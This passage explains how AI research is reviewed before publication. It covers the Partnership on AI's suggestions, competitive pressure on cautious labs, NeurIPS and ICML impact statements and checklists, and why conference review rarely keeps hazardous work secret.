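The Partnership also described what can go wrong if only some organisations adopt such rules. A company that delays a release to prepare safeguards may see a competitor launch a similar system first. A conference may reject a paper because its authors withheld dangerous data. A talented young researcher may choose an employer with no review process because publishing freely is better for their career. These cases are hypothetical, but the GPT-2 copies showed how easily something like the first can happen.

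The Partnership suggests creating a pool of outside experts to advise on difficult papers under confidentiality agreements. This would help small laboratories that can't afford their own reviewers, and the experts would have less to gain from the decision than the researchers' employer would. Companies with their own policies on information hazards, such as Conjecture, have mostly relied on internal judgement.

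Conferences have more power than the Partnership because researchers need their papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the possible social effects of their work, both good and bad. It also introduced an ethics review for papers that raised concerns, but rejected only a handful of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The next year it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

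Under the 2025 checklist, authors had to answer whether they had discussed harmful uses and described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" and explain why. ICML, another leading conference, required an impact statement in 2025 but let most authors state, in a standard sentence, that they saw no consequences they needed to highlight.

These rules have changed what authors write about their research, but there is little evidence that they have changed which research gets published. The published statements cannot show whether they have, because a researcher who abandons a dangerous project after thinking about its consequences leaves no paper. A better test would compare authors' release plans before a review with what they released after it.

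Conference review also usually comes too late to keep anything secret. AI researchers often post their papers online before a conference reviews them, and a company can release a model without submitting a paper. If a conference rejects a paper that is already online, the authors lose some prestige, but anyone can still read it.
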